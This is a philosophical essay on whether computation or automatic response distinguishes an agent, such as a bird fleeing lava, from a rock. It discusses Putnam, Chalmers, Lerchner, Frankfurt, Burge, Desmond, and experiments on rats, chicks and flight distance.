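| Minute | Rock's temperature | State | Step in ABAB | Step in an escape routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 300 °C | s1 | A | Notice heat on the left |
| 2 | 300 to 550 °C | s2 | B | Choose to go right |
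| 3 | 550 to 750 °C | s3 | A | Take off |
| 4 | 750 to 900 °C | s4 | B | Stop when the air is cool |

By the last column, the rock has run an escape routine without moving.

Putnam was attacking functionalism, the view that having a mind means having the right functional organisation, which many functionalists understand as running the right computation. If a rock runs every computation, functionalism implies that rocks have minds. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* mentions John Searle's similar claim from 1992 that the wall behind him implements Wordstar, an early word processor. Norton's *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (2009) reports a talk in which the philosopher Mark Sprevak explained why this might be so. A wall contains so many interacting atoms that some pattern among them probably matches the activity of a computer running a word processor.

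Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could settle the matter, so he doesn't rely on the reply that "s1 or s3" is not a natural state.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers argues instead that the rock does not follow the automaton's rules. The rule "A leads to B" has to hold however the system gets into A, but in Putnam's construction it holds only for what happened in those four minutes. If rain had fallen on the rock in the second minute, the rock might have ended up in none of the four states. Putnam's argument that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next assumes knowledge of everything that would affect the rock in the meantime.

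The construction also leaves out states that the automaton never enters during the run. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, and C leads to D. For the rock to implement the automaton, some state of the rock must correspond to C, and a rock in that state would have to go on to one corresponding to D. The mapping doesn't establish either condition, because it covers only a single run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace.

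Chalmers then shows that Putnam could easily repair both faults. The rock needs a "clock", a part that reliably passes through a sequence of states, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever state it is set to. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a scratch as the dial. Let [i, j] stand for clock state i and dial state j. With the dial at 1, the states [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on can stand for A, B, A and so on. With the dial at 2, [1,2] can stand for C and [2,2] for D. The rock never leaves the first sequence, but it would have gone from C to D if somebody had moved the dial to 2. A system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

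Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to matter. They go through a fixed sequence of states, whereas a bird responds to what it meets. An automaton for the bird needs rules such as "if the glow is on the left, turn right" and "if the glow is on the right, turn left". Anything that implements it must be such that it would turn left if the glow were on the right, even if the lava only ever comes from the left. A rock with a clock doesn't meet this condition, because it goes through the same sequence wherever the glow is.

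Even this condition is too weak. If a system also keeps a record of all its inputs, one can map each possible record to the state the automaton would be in after those inputs. The system then implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs as itself. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that tests whether a number is prime and outputs zero whatever the result. Given a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine implements the second. The rock is still excluded, because it cannot fly. But if implementation depends almost entirely on inputs and outputs, saying that the bird computes adds almost nothing to a description of its behaviour.

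### States with parts

Chalmers's solution is to require that the states have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values, one for each part, and the rules determine each part's next value from the present values and the inputs. A system implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of values. An automaton with ten on-off parts has 1,024 combinations. If an observer only labels a rock's states after the fact, the rules will almost certainly fail when the parts are recombined.

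One could still cheat by making each part record the previous values of all the parts. With three parts, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be

3^100 ≈ 5 × 10^47

times as long as at the start, and they would soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers concedes that such a monster would meet his definition and that the definition needs a further condition to exclude it. He also thinks that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers often store a value wherever there is free space.

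This is a good answer to Putnam, but it does not leave the rock without any computation. Divide the stone into thin layers and take the temperature of each layer as one part. With a suitable time step, a simple discrete version of the heat equation gives each layer the average of its neighbours' temperatures:

Tᵢ(next) = ½(Tᵢ₋₁ + Tᵢ₊₁)

A layer of the stone with neighbours at 1,000 °C and 200 °C changes to 600 °C, the average of the two. If the hotter neighbour had been at 800 °C, the layer would have changed to 500 °C. The layers occupy separate regions, and the rule holds for any combination of temperatures. Apart from rounding errors, the stone meets Chalmers's conditions for a machine that computes averages.

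Chalmers would probably not object, since he accepts that every system implements at least a trivial automaton with one state, and claims only that few systems implement a given complex one. But if every system computes something, computing alone cannot distinguish the bird from the rock. The criterion has to specify which kind of computation matters. The version about picking the action that best satisfies one's preferences specifies a kind, but it relies on preferences, which a criterion for agency should help to explain.

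### Branches that never run

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to the requirement that a system be ready for inputs it never receives. He uses a machine that Alan Turing described, a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a brake is on. If the brake stays off for seven steps, the wheel passes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, just as a wheel without a brake would.

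Bishop imagines a robot that looks at a red square and has a vivid experience of red. Its program contains many branches for other inputs. Bishop deletes the branches that the program does not enter, one at a time, until only a fixed sequence of steps remains. If the ability to respond to other inputs were necessary for the experience, the experience would have to change at some point in this process. Bishop finds that implausible, because each deletion removes only code that was never going to run. He concludes that if the original robot has experiences, so does the final one, and so does any rock that passes through a matching sequence of states.

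According to Bishop, Chalmers answers that the last robot merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies that damage to the first robot's camera could make the robot report red forever, and that its program would still run as before on the same data.

The argument has some force against the idea that a computation produces experience, because what someone feels now seems to depend on what is happening now. It is a much weaker objection to using counterfactuals to define computation or agency. A wheel with a brake and a wheel without one are different machines even if nobody touches the brake. A bird whose nervous system could only send it west would escape lava from the east but fly into lava from the west. Under both Nagel's persistence condition and Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation, this bird differs in goal-directedness from one that can flee in either direction.

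### Where the work is done

Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, argues that the computation happens in the construction of the mapping. One can "implement" any program with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on by pairing each number with a step of the program, but whoever makes the list has to run the program first. The numbers therefore don't perform the computation, and neither does Putnam's rock, whose physical states are paired with program steps in the same way.

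Manheim makes the same point about a waterfall that plays chess, an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Someone could map chess positions to patterns in the water, and later patterns to moves. But finding a mapping that yields good moves takes as much work as playing chess without the waterfall.

A comment in the discussion under Manheim's essay describes how one could match a sandstorm to a mind. If the bits 1011 describe the mind and 0110 describe the sand, writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree gives the key 1101. Comparing the key with the sand in the same way gives back 1011. This would work for any sand, provided that somebody already knew the state of the mind and had made a new key.

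One of several objections from other commenters is that the mapping does not move the sand or the rock, and a brain computes without anyone having drawn up a mapping for it, so it should not matter where or whether somebody worked one out. This seems right, but it does not affect a better version of Manheim's argument, which depends on how complex the mapping would have to be compared with the computation. A short rule connects the voltages in a calculator to sums, whether or not anybody has written it down, but no short rule connects the states of a rock to the moves of a chess game.

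Manheim also claims that a mapping for every possible program would require solving the halting problem, the provably unsolvable problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. A commenter asked why anyone would need to cover every program. Putnam's construction concerns a finite number of steps, and one can list those without knowing whether the program ever stops, so this part of the argument seems unnecessary. Manheim conceded to another critic that "refuting" was perhaps too strong.

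One commenter suggested a way to measure how much of the work a physical process does:

K(brain | sand) / K(brain)

K(brain) is the length of the shortest program that prints a record of the brain's activity, and K(brain | sand) is the length when the program can also use a record of the sandstorm. If the ratio K(brain | sand)/K(brain) is near 1, the sandstorm record barely shortens the program. A ratio near 0 might mean that the sand is doing what the brain does. But a recording of the brain's activity would also give a ratio near 0, even though playing a recording is not thinking.

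The bird and the rock raise a different problem for this approach. A very simple rule can find the escape direction from the rock's temperature, because the warmer side faces the lava and the cooler side faces safety. A test of simplicity would therefore count the rock as having computed the escape direction about as well as the bird. But nothing in the rock uses this information, whereas the bird uses it to control its wings.

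### Weighing interpretations by simplicity

Tomasik, who attributes some consciousness to every computation, does not try to identify one correct interpretation of a physical system. He proposes to count all of them and give more weight to the better ones. His concern is how much a system matters morally, and he calculates the value of a system p as

Σᵢ V(c(p,i)) · w(p,i,c(p,i))

Here i is an interpretation, c(p,i) is the computation that p performs under that interpretation, V is the moral value of the computation and w is the weight of the interpretation. The weights add up to 1. One option he suggests is making each weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the physical states into the steps of the computation.

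The formula can measure agency if V is instead a score for how much a computation resembles an agent's. Suppose the rock has only two interpretations. One treats it as averaging temperatures, takes 20 bits to specify and scores 0. The other treats it as running an escape routine, takes 50 bits and scores 1. The second gets about 2^(−30) of the weight, so the rock's agency is about one billionth. This is a sensible way to treat far-fetched interpretations, because it gives them very little weight without ruling them out.

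Giving more weight to interpretations with shorter programs also makes sensible interpretations of the bird negligible. A program that describes how the bird's nerve signals carry out an escape is long. A very short program can call everything before noon "state 1" and everything after noon "state 2", which makes the bird a machine that changes state once. Tomasik notices that the weights favour simple computations, and he considers accepting that these matter most morally. But a measure of agency is not much use if a bird scores close to zero on it.

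He also considers weighting interpretations as a scientist weighs theories, by both their simplicity and how well they predict the physical details:

P(c,i | p) ∝ P(p | c,i) · P(c,i)

Judging interpretations by their simplicity and accuracy penalises the two-state machine for predicting so little. But as observations accumulate, the best interpretation may become the laws of physics, which the bird and the rock both obey. An observer who wants to find the escape routine has to choose an intermediate level of detail, and simplicity and accuracy do not determine which one.

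Reliability and readiness for other inputs can also raise or lower a weight in Tomasik's scheme. He does not require either, partly because he shares Bishop's worry about branches that never run.

### Computing as a function

Another way to exclude the stone's averaging is to require more of a computer than the right pattern of causes. On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism that has the function of computing. Accounts of this kind, as Bishop and Nasuto (2026) describe them in *From Maps to Metabolism*, treat computation as a property of physical mechanisms made of causally organised parts, and hold that the functional roles of those parts determine what the mechanism computes. Bishop and Nasuto reject these accounts.

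A calculator's circuits are supposed to turn the keys someone presses into the correct sum. A stone's layers are not supposed to do anything, so they do not compute averages, even though their temperatures follow the formula. The account also explains why a worn calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 has made a mistake. If computing only required matching some automaton, the calculator would be implementing a different one without error.

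The drawback is that computation now depends on function. Whether the bird's brain computes depends on whether it has the function of computing, and accounts of function disagree about this. If functions are selected effects, the chance duplicate of the bird does not compute anything while it flies from the lava, but if they come from present self-maintenance, it does. If computation presupposes function, it can neither settle this dispute nor replace function as the mark of an agent.

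The computational proposal needs some notion of what a part is supposed to do if it is to exclude the stone. A defender might say that "function" here means only what a part contributes to the behaviour of the whole. But the outer layers of the stone contribute to the melting of the core by passing heat inwards, so on that definition the stone would again count as a computer.

Agency could still require both functions that concern the agent's own survival or reproduction and computation to fulfil them. Whether it does depends on whether goals and computation occur together.

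### Computing without goals, and goals without computing

Computation and goal-directedness can each occur without the other. A calculator left adding numbers in a drawer computes by almost any standard, but it has no evident goal. It does nothing to finish the sum if its battery runs down, and it does not matter to the calculator whether the sum is right.

Two devices can also compute the same thing and differ in whether they pursue anything. Flint's program for finding the square root of two could work by repeatedly replacing its estimate x with

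½(x + 2/x)

A program can find the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with 5, the next values are about 2.7, 1.72, 1.44 and 1.414, so the program recovers. A lookup table that lists 1.414 next to "square root of two" gives the same answer, but if someone overwrites that entry with 5, the table will give 5 from then on. The two devices respond differently to interference, and we could not tell this from knowing only which function they compute.

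The standard example of a goal without computation is the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. As it slows down, they drop and the valve opens again. If the arms are light, have length l and hang from hinges on the spindle's axis, they settle at an angle θ to the spindle given by

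cos θ = g/(lω²)

where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms 0.4 metres long, the angle is about 60 degrees at 7 radians per second and about 47 degrees at 6. The governor passes Nagel's test for the same reasons as the thermostat, so on the behavioural account it is goal-directed.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to question whether thinking has to be computation. A device could control an engine by measuring its speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction, moving the valve and repeating these steps. In Watt's governor, the arms and the valve instead move together, each continuously affecting the other through the engine. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, think most people would agree that the governor follows its physical dynamics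 and performs no computations. They add that a step-by-step version would work much worse.

One reply is that the governor does compute. The angle of its arms varies with the engine's speed, and the linkage uses the angle to set the valve, so the angle stands for the speed much as a number would. This reply is stronger than the claim that rocks compute, because the governor uses the angle for something. But if that is enough for computation, "it computes" means little more than "it corrects its errors by feedback", and the proposal is no longer an alternative to the behavioural account.

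One can also write a program that predicts the governor's movements. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands answer that a system does not carry out a computation just because someone can model it as one. Astronomers can calculate the orbits of planets, for example, without the planets calculating anything.

A defender of the computational proposal could instead deny that the governor has a goal. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands lean towards this view. They suggest that people see computation in such devices because they ascribe goals to processes that presumably have none. On the organisational account too, the governor's goal belongs to the engineers. But on that account the governor already fails to be an agent because it does not maintain itself, and adding a microchip would neither change that nor give the governor a goal of its own.

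### Lerchner's mapmaker

All these proposals assume that some physical systems really do compute. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, denies that symbolic computation is ever intrinsic to a physical process. He argues that it is a description, which requires a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who divides continuous physical changes into a finite set of meaningful symbols. He mainly wants to show that running a program cannot produce consciousness. But if he is right, computation cannot distinguish the bird from the rock either, because neither computes anything unless such an agent describes it that way.

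The argument depends on distinguishing discretisation from alphabetisation. Discretisation is a physical process in which a system settles into stable states, as when a transistor holds a steady voltage despite small disturbances. Alphabetisation is the assignment of those states to symbols, as when an engineer treats every voltage in a certain range as a 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts has physical effects in the machine, but it doesn't affect the computation, because the engineer has assigned both voltages to the same symbol. Lerchner infers that the rules of the computation come from the engineer.

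Lerchner supports this with a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Read with one key, the sequence is a melody. Read with others, it is the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices or noise. Nothing in the physics makes one reading more correct than another. He uses the example against Piccinini, who defines computation as the manipulation of "digits", meaning states that a mechanism's own organisation distinguishes. Lerchner accepts that mechanisms have stable states but argues that these are not an alphabet until somebody makes them one. Bishop and Nasuto agree, and add that an observer also chooses where the system ends.

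Sprevak had defended a milder view in the talk that Norton reports. He thought a computer implements patterns among representations that people create. If aliens worked out suitable representations in a brick wall, the wall could be their computer.

*Computation Enables Action*, a published reply to Lerchner, starts from the premise that there is nothing magical about biological brains. This premise alone does not weaken Lerchner's argument, because he allows that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution.

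Chalmers's account of implementation is thirty years older but provides a stronger reply. He agrees that most systems implement more than one computation and that an observer may choose which to talk about, but he holds that whether a system implements a given computation is an objective matter. Suppose a logic gate's output is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage means 1, this is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage means 0, the same gate is an OR gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. Nothing in the gate determines what high voltage means, but the output depends on the inputs in the same way under either reading, and a lump of basalt doesn't have that pattern of dependence under any reading.

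A description doesn't depend on minds just because it groups many physical states together. "Liquid" covers a huge number of molecular arrangements, but rocks melted before anyone classified those arrangements as liquid. In a logic gate, 2.0 and 2.1 volts belong together because the next component responds to both in the same way.

This reply does not account for meaning, because the pattern of dependence in Lerchner's device does not make its voltages about music or share prices. Teleosemantics offers a way to explain what the bird's alarm is about without appealing to a conscious mapmaker. Lerchner would reject that explanation because he thinks concepts have to come from experience.

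Yet Lerchner also says that an organism does not choose how to divide up its surroundings, and that its metabolism directly filters them into discrete states. If a physical process can do this in a bird without an interpreter, the need to group states does not by itself show that computation requires one. Lerchner can answer that metabolism is special because it gives rise to experience. But that is a claim about where consciousness comes from, and his argument was supposed to work without a theory of consciousness.

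## Whether an automatic escape is enough for agency

A bird might escape from lava by a fixed reflex, taking off as soon as the glare reaches its eyes. It would get to safety, but one could object that it only reacted, much as a mousetrap does. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what an action requires beyond being a useful response. Some philosophers require only that the creature guide its own movement. Others, along with some psychologists, require it to choose between aims or to know what its movement will bring about.

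### Guidance by the whole creature

In 1978, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the problem of action as that of explaining the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to it. Donald Davidson had found the mark of action in intention. Frankfurt objected that the same contrast exists in spiders. The lecture slides *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* reconstruct his reasoning roughly as follows:

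1. Some of a spider's movements are actions and others merely happen to it. A spider that runs across its web is doing something, while a spider whose legs somebody else is moving is not.
2. The contrast is the same in people.
3. Spiders do not form intentions or deliberate.
4. Intention therefore cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and so it cannot explain it in people either.

Both main premises are open to doubt. Another set of slides, *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, questions whether spiders lack intentions and points to research on spider cognition. Someone could also deny that the contrast is the same for humans and spiders, and say that human action requires intention while a spider's requires something simpler.

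Frankfurt's own answer appealed to guidance, which Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, develops into an account that identifies agency by control. A creature can guide a movement without intervening in it, as long as it is ready to intervene. In Frankfurt's example, a driver who lets a car coast downhill is still driving because he would steer or brake if something went wrong. A bird that glides away from the lava with its wings held still guides its flight in the same way.

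But readiness to correct a movement is not enough for agency. The bird's pupils narrow in the glare and keep adjusting as the light changes. This process serves a purpose and corrects itself, yet it seems wrong to say that the bird is doing it. Frankfurt said that human pupils are guided by a mechanism inside the person, not by the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of action draws a similar distinction. People "do" something in a minimal sense when they cough, blink or thrash about in a seizure, but they are usually passive. By contrast, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and their movements have a purpose for the spider. It is hard to say what it takes for the spider, and not just some part of it, to be in control.

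Tyler Burge tried to define a basic kind of agency without appealing to beliefs or intentions. He calls it primitive agency, and defines it as coordinated, functional behaviour of the whole organism that comes from its central behavioural capacities. His standard examples are swimming, eating, hunting and looking after young, and he thinks that single-celled organisms such as paramecia probably have it too. Shivering and sneezing are useful but not actions, because they come from peripheral systems. Inflexibility alone does not disqualify a reflex. He thinks that the simplest agency may consist only of reacting, provided that the reaction involves the creature's central capacities.

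By this standard, a bird that flies off and steers round a branch has acted, even if it could not have helped taking off. Freezing in the glare does not count as acting. Burge treats a deer's freezing in headlights as passive because the function of freezing is to shut down the central capacities. Panting on the nest would presumably be passive too, like shivering.

These verdicts sound right, but they depend on what "central" means. If it refers to a central nervous system, paramecia have no central capacities and cannot act. If it refers to any process that coordinates several parts of the body, coughing qualifies, because it requires precise timing between the throat, chest and abdomen. Burge offers his description as a guide, not a definition, so he can accept some unclear cases. But he doesn't explain in biological terms which capacities a paramecium uses in swimming that a human doesn't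 use in coughing, and a startled take-off lies between the two.

### Control from within

For Babcock and McShea, agency depends on whether the main source of a system's direction lies inside or outside it. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out, however hard she swims against it. The other swims out to get away from noisy children. The noise is outside her too, but her wish for quiet directs her muscles, so only the second swimmer acts.

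They distinguish control from mere causation. In their sense, A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. Someone who throws a pair of dice determines how the dice land but does not control it. A bird that steers controls where it ends up, but like the dice thrower, a bird that bursts into the air in whatever direction it happens to be facing determines the outcome without controlling it.

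A food gradient directs part of a bacterium's movement, so Babcock and McShea say that a bacterium in a gradient has less agency than one wandering where there is none. They say the same of a dung beetle that can see the sky compared with one whose view is blocked. Surprisingly, the bird would then have less agency while fleeing the lava than while hopping about aimlessly on a mild day. Babcock and McShea welcome this result. The wandering bacterium eventually starves, and they think that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency, giving some up to make use of their surroundings.

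A seizure makes it hard to accept that movement directed from within is enough for agency. The thrashing comes entirely from activity in the person's brain, yet it is a standard example of something that merely happens to someone. Babcock and McShea could reply that the person's wants have lost control of the muscles. That works for people, but a bacterium has no wants, so the reply gives no way to distinguish its self-directed movements from its convulsions. Their account gives the reflexive bird plenty of agency, but its standard is so low that a hurricane also has some, because the storm's rotation directs its eye.

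### The robot lawnmower

The opposite complaint is that even skilful, goal-directed behaviour may not be the organism's own doing. In the draft paper *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond (2023) argues that if a bacterium swims up a food gradient because natural selection gave it a mechanism for doing so, it causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does. On this view, the real cause is whatever designed the mechanism, which is engineers for the lawnmower and natural selection for the bacterium. Anyone who equates agency with goal-directed function therefore has no good reason to deny that a robot lawnmower is an agent.

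Desmond writes the relation between stimulus and response as

B = f(Γ)

where Γ is everything the organism senses and B is what it does. If f amounts to a list of commands, such as "if there is a glow on the left, fly right", selection could have settled every response in advance.

One answer is that selection cannot have prepared a creature for situations its ancestors never met, and most birds' ancestors would never have met lava. But Desmond points out that a new situation may consist of signs the ancestors did meet, such as heat and glare, in a new setting.

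He himself proposes that an organism acts when it deliberates, meaning that it weighs several aims without a predetermined outcome and then settles on one. This doesn't require a nervous system. He compares a judge who considers all the circumstances of a case with one who follows a table that takes 25 per cent off the sentence when three criteria are met and 30 per cent when four are. The second judge only calculates, because whoever wrote the table did the deliberating. In another example, a lion approaches a gazelle that is feeding. The gazelle's feeding mechanism inclines it to stay, its escape mechanism inclines it to run, and at a certain distance neither prevails. The gazelle acts because it resolves this conflict itself, which it may do by shifting its head for a better view or by moving off a little to see whether the lion follows.

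A rock balanced on a cliff edge could also go either way until a breeze tips it. Desmond excludes it because an outside force breaks the balance and the rock does nothing to affect the outcome. The lion's next step may tip the balance for the gazelle too, but the gazelle's own processing determines what effect that step has.

By this standard, a bird that flies from the lava does not act if it has nothing to lose by leaving, but it might if it has eggs, because protecting them conflicts with escaping. The same take-off, equally well steered, would then be an action only if the bird had a reason to stay, which is odd. Desmond can accept this, since he thinks that agency belongs to particular pieces of behaviour and that the question of whether a whole organism is an agent is badly formed.

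A more serious problem is that very little seems to lie between calculation and chance. If a rule for weighing food against danger determines what the gazelle does, natural selection may have produced that rule. If nothing determines it, the choice is random, and Desmond agrees that random choices are not deliberation. His main evidence for a third possibility comes from peahens, which respond to at least six visible features of a peacock and to the vibration of his feathers. They almost always reject a peacock with too few eyespots, but no single feature guarantees acceptance. Desmond infers that peahens are choosier than selection would make them. But researchers' failure to find a rule is weak evidence that none exists, and he grants that a hidden variable could overturn the inference.

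The lawnmower comparison is also weaker than it seems, because natural selection doesn't steer the bird while it is flying. If we attributed everything a mechanism does to an earlier cause of that mechanism, we would have to attribute most human actions to parents and teachers.

### What rats know about levers

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a test that doesn't depend on who designed the mechanism. Under their test, an animal's act is intentional only if it depends on a belief about its result and a desire for that result. The act should therefore change if its effects change or if the animal stops wanting them. This is a standard for intentional action, so a creature that fails it might still be an agent in a weaker sense.

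Adams and Dickinson had published an experiment on the second condition in 1981. It worked as follows:

1. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet. They also received another kind free, whatever they did.
2. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they had eaten one of the two kinds, until they refused it. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for others it was the free kind.
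3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced any food.

Rats that had come to dislike the pellets earned by pressing the lever pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones. All of them had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to pellets they disliked, because no pellets arrived. If reward had only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, both groups should have pressed equally. The rats must have retained some information about which food the lever produced and combined it with their new dislike of that food.

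The result does not hold for every lever press. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once they no longer wanted the food, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing. The extra practice had turned pressing into a habit, but an observer could not have told this from watching a single press.

A single escape doesn't show whether the bird flies because of what it expects to find. To test this, an experimenter could teach the bird that a certain perch leads to a cool box, separately make the box unpleasant, and then see whether the bird still heads for the perch when a lamp glows. If it went elsewhere, its flight would depend on what it expected to find. If it still went to the perch, it would be acting from habit or reflex. Neither result would show how the bird responds to lava it has never seen before, when it has had no chance to learn what flying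 away achieves.

### Chicks through the looking-glass

The other condition requires behaviour to change when its effects do. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a straight runway with a food cup they already knew. The cup moved whenever the chick moved, and always in the same direction. For 20 control chicks it moved half as far as the chick, and for 20 experimental chicks it moved twice as far. If the cup starts at a distance d and the chick walks a distance x towards it, the gap becomes

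gap = d + (m − 1)x

where m is 0.5 for the control chicks and 2 for the others. Suppose that the cup is one metre away. A control chick reaches it after walking two metres. An experimental chick that walks one metre towards it finds it two metres away, but if the chick walks one metre in the other direction, the cup follows for two metres and the two meet. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's looking-glass world, where Alice has to walk away from things to reach them.

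The control chicks did well even though each step achieved only half as much as usual. In the other runway, each step had the opposite of its usual effect, and the experimental chicks mostly kept running after the cup and driving it away instead of reversing direction. Approaching food usually looks like a clear case of goal-directed behaviour, since a chick will do it from any starting point and will catch up with food that moves, and the control chicks' success shows how robust it is. But the chicks' approach seems to have depended on a fixed link between seeing food and moving towards it, not on knowledge of what moving towards it would do. It also fails the formal test of adapting to changed effects.

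The chicks might have learned how the cup behaved and still been unable to hold themselves back, as people sometimes do the wrong thing in a skid although they know better. The result does not show that everything chicks do is equally rigid. Approaching food brings it closer in nearly every situation a chick will meet, so there was little selection pressure for chicks to be able to change this response.

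The same is true of flying away from heat. If someone built an aviary in which retreating from a hot lamp brought the lamp nearer, a bird that kept retreating would be behaving like the chicks. This would suggest that its escape is automatic, but the escape would work just as well on a real hillside. An automatic response even has an advantage there, since a bird that had to learn by trial and error which direction led away from lava might die on its first attempt.

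### How birds decide when to leave

Part of a bird's escape equipment does look automatic. In the 1990s, Barrie Frost and his colleagues found neurons in the pigeon's brain that respond to objects on a collision course. An object of width w at distance d fills an angle θ of roughly w/d in the bird's view. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about wv/d², and dividing one by the other gives

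θ / (dθ/dt) ≈ d/v

which is the time left before the collision. A brain can therefore obtain this time from the image alone, without first working out how large, how far away or how fast the object is. Some of the neurons began to fire at about the same time before impact whatever the object's size and speed.

These cells are better suited to detecting hawks than lava. A flow that advances at 1 km an hour covers about 28 centimetres in a second, so a neuron that fires roughly a second before contact would fire when the lava was almost touching the bird. The heat would have driven the bird off or killed it long before then. Escape from lava is therefore more likely to depend on heat and glare. Even for hawks, a specialised detector doesn't show that the whole escape is a reflex, because its signal could be one of several things that affect whether the bird leaves.

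Research on flight distance suggests that other things do matter. In 1986, Ron Ydenberg and Lawrence Dill argued that prey should not flee as soon as they notice a predator. They should wait until the danger of staying outweighs the cost of leaving. With made-up numbers, let the danger of staying be 100/d when the predator is d metres away, and let C be the cost of leaving. The animal should go when

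100/d = C

If the animal would lose 5 units by leaving, it should flee when the predator is 20 metres away. If it is feeding on something unusually good and would lose 10, it should wait until the predator is 10 metres away. Field studies have since found many animals that allow a closer approach when they have more to lose by leaving.

Such an animal doesn't have the simplest reflex, which would make it flee at the same distance every time. Desmond's gazelle is only an illustration, so it needs this sort of evidence, but the evidence doesn't settle his question. The equation above is a rule, and an engineer could build it into a lawnmower that balanced the value of uncut grass against the risk from an approaching dog. Even the water flea *Daphnia*, a tiny crustacean, finds its depth by combining several cues about competing needs. The evidence also doesn't meet the psychologists' standard,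 because an animal can be sensitive to hunger and danger without knowing what running away will achieve. If the bird stays longer when it has eggs, its escape is flexible, but it could still be automatic.

### Responding to signs

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that goal-directed actions generally start and stop in response to markers, physical things that indicate something the organism needs to deal with. This is a good reason to reject the idea that a real agent responds to danger itself while an automatic creature responds only to signs of it, such as a glow.

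Blood clotting is their main example. An injury to a blood vessel exposes collagen, a large protein. Platelets, the cell fragments that begin a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids that repeats along the collagen, rather than to the injury itself. Injuries vary enormously but this sequence is always the same, so platelets can respond quickly and reliably. They can also respond by mistake, because a fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same sequence when there is no wound, and the resulting clot may block the artery. Stopping an activity can also depend on a marker. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until they arrived would eat far too much. A stretched stomach helps to end the meal sooner.

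Anything that senses the world has to rely on such markers, so relying on them does not make the bird's escape a mere reaction. A geologist who runs from a red glow is also responding to a marker. Hill and colleagues also use markers to criticise field theory. The worm *C. elegans* approaches food by its smell, and some harmful bacteria smell like food. After a bad experience, worms can learn to avoid the smell. The bacteria have not changed, so the field alone cannot explain the new behaviour.

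Learning what a new cue signals is different from learning what one's own movements do. The worm learns that a smell signals harm, and then avoids it as it avoids other harmful things. Likewise, a bird that learned to flee from the smell of sulphur would be responding to a new cue with the same escape. Hershberger's chicks had already learned to recognise the food cup, but they could not learn to walk away from it in order to eat. The rats' lever pressing is stronger evidence of control over action, because it changed when the food lost its value, even though the lever looked and felt the same.

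Hill and colleagues think goal-directed action doesn't require beliefs or desires, and they count blood clotting as an example. This conflicts with Frankfurt and Burge's view that an action must belong to the whole creature. When a person's blood clots, hardly anyone would say that the person has done something. Clotting can succeed, fail, start too late or go too far, so Hill and colleagues seem right that it is subject to norms. But if being subject to norms is enough for action, the bird's pupils also act, and we lose the original contrast between what a creature does and what happens inside it.

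### The bacterium under each standard

A bacterium swimming towards food is a harder case for these standards than the bird, because it has little machinery beyond its automatic responses.

| Standard | The bird flying from lava | The bacterium swimming towards food |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: the creature guides the movement | Acts, if it steers | Unclear: it corrects its course, but it is hard to separate from its mechanisms |
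| Burge: coordinated behaviour from central capacities | Acts, but not if it freezes | Probably acts, as paramecia do |
| Babcock and McShea: control from within | Has a good deal of agency, though less while the heat directs it | Has a little agency, and more where there is no food gradient |
| Desmond: resolving a conflict between aims | Acts if something such as a nest gives it a reason to stay | Undecided |
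| Heyes and Dickinson: belief about effects and desire for them | One escape cannot show it | No evidence that it meets the standard |
| Hill and colleagues: action on markers, open to mistakes | Acts | Acts |

Desmond leaves open whether the bacterium *E. coli* is an agent. It has several kinds of receptor that work together in clusters, and when they receive conflicting signals, the bacterium may pause before moving on. If selection fixed how the clusters resolve such conflicts, the pause is only part of a calculation. If the arrangement of receptors is specific to the individual cell, Desmond thinks there would be some reason to credit the cell with the outcome. This seems generous, because an accidental arrangement of receptors is no more the bacterium's own achievement than an inherited one.

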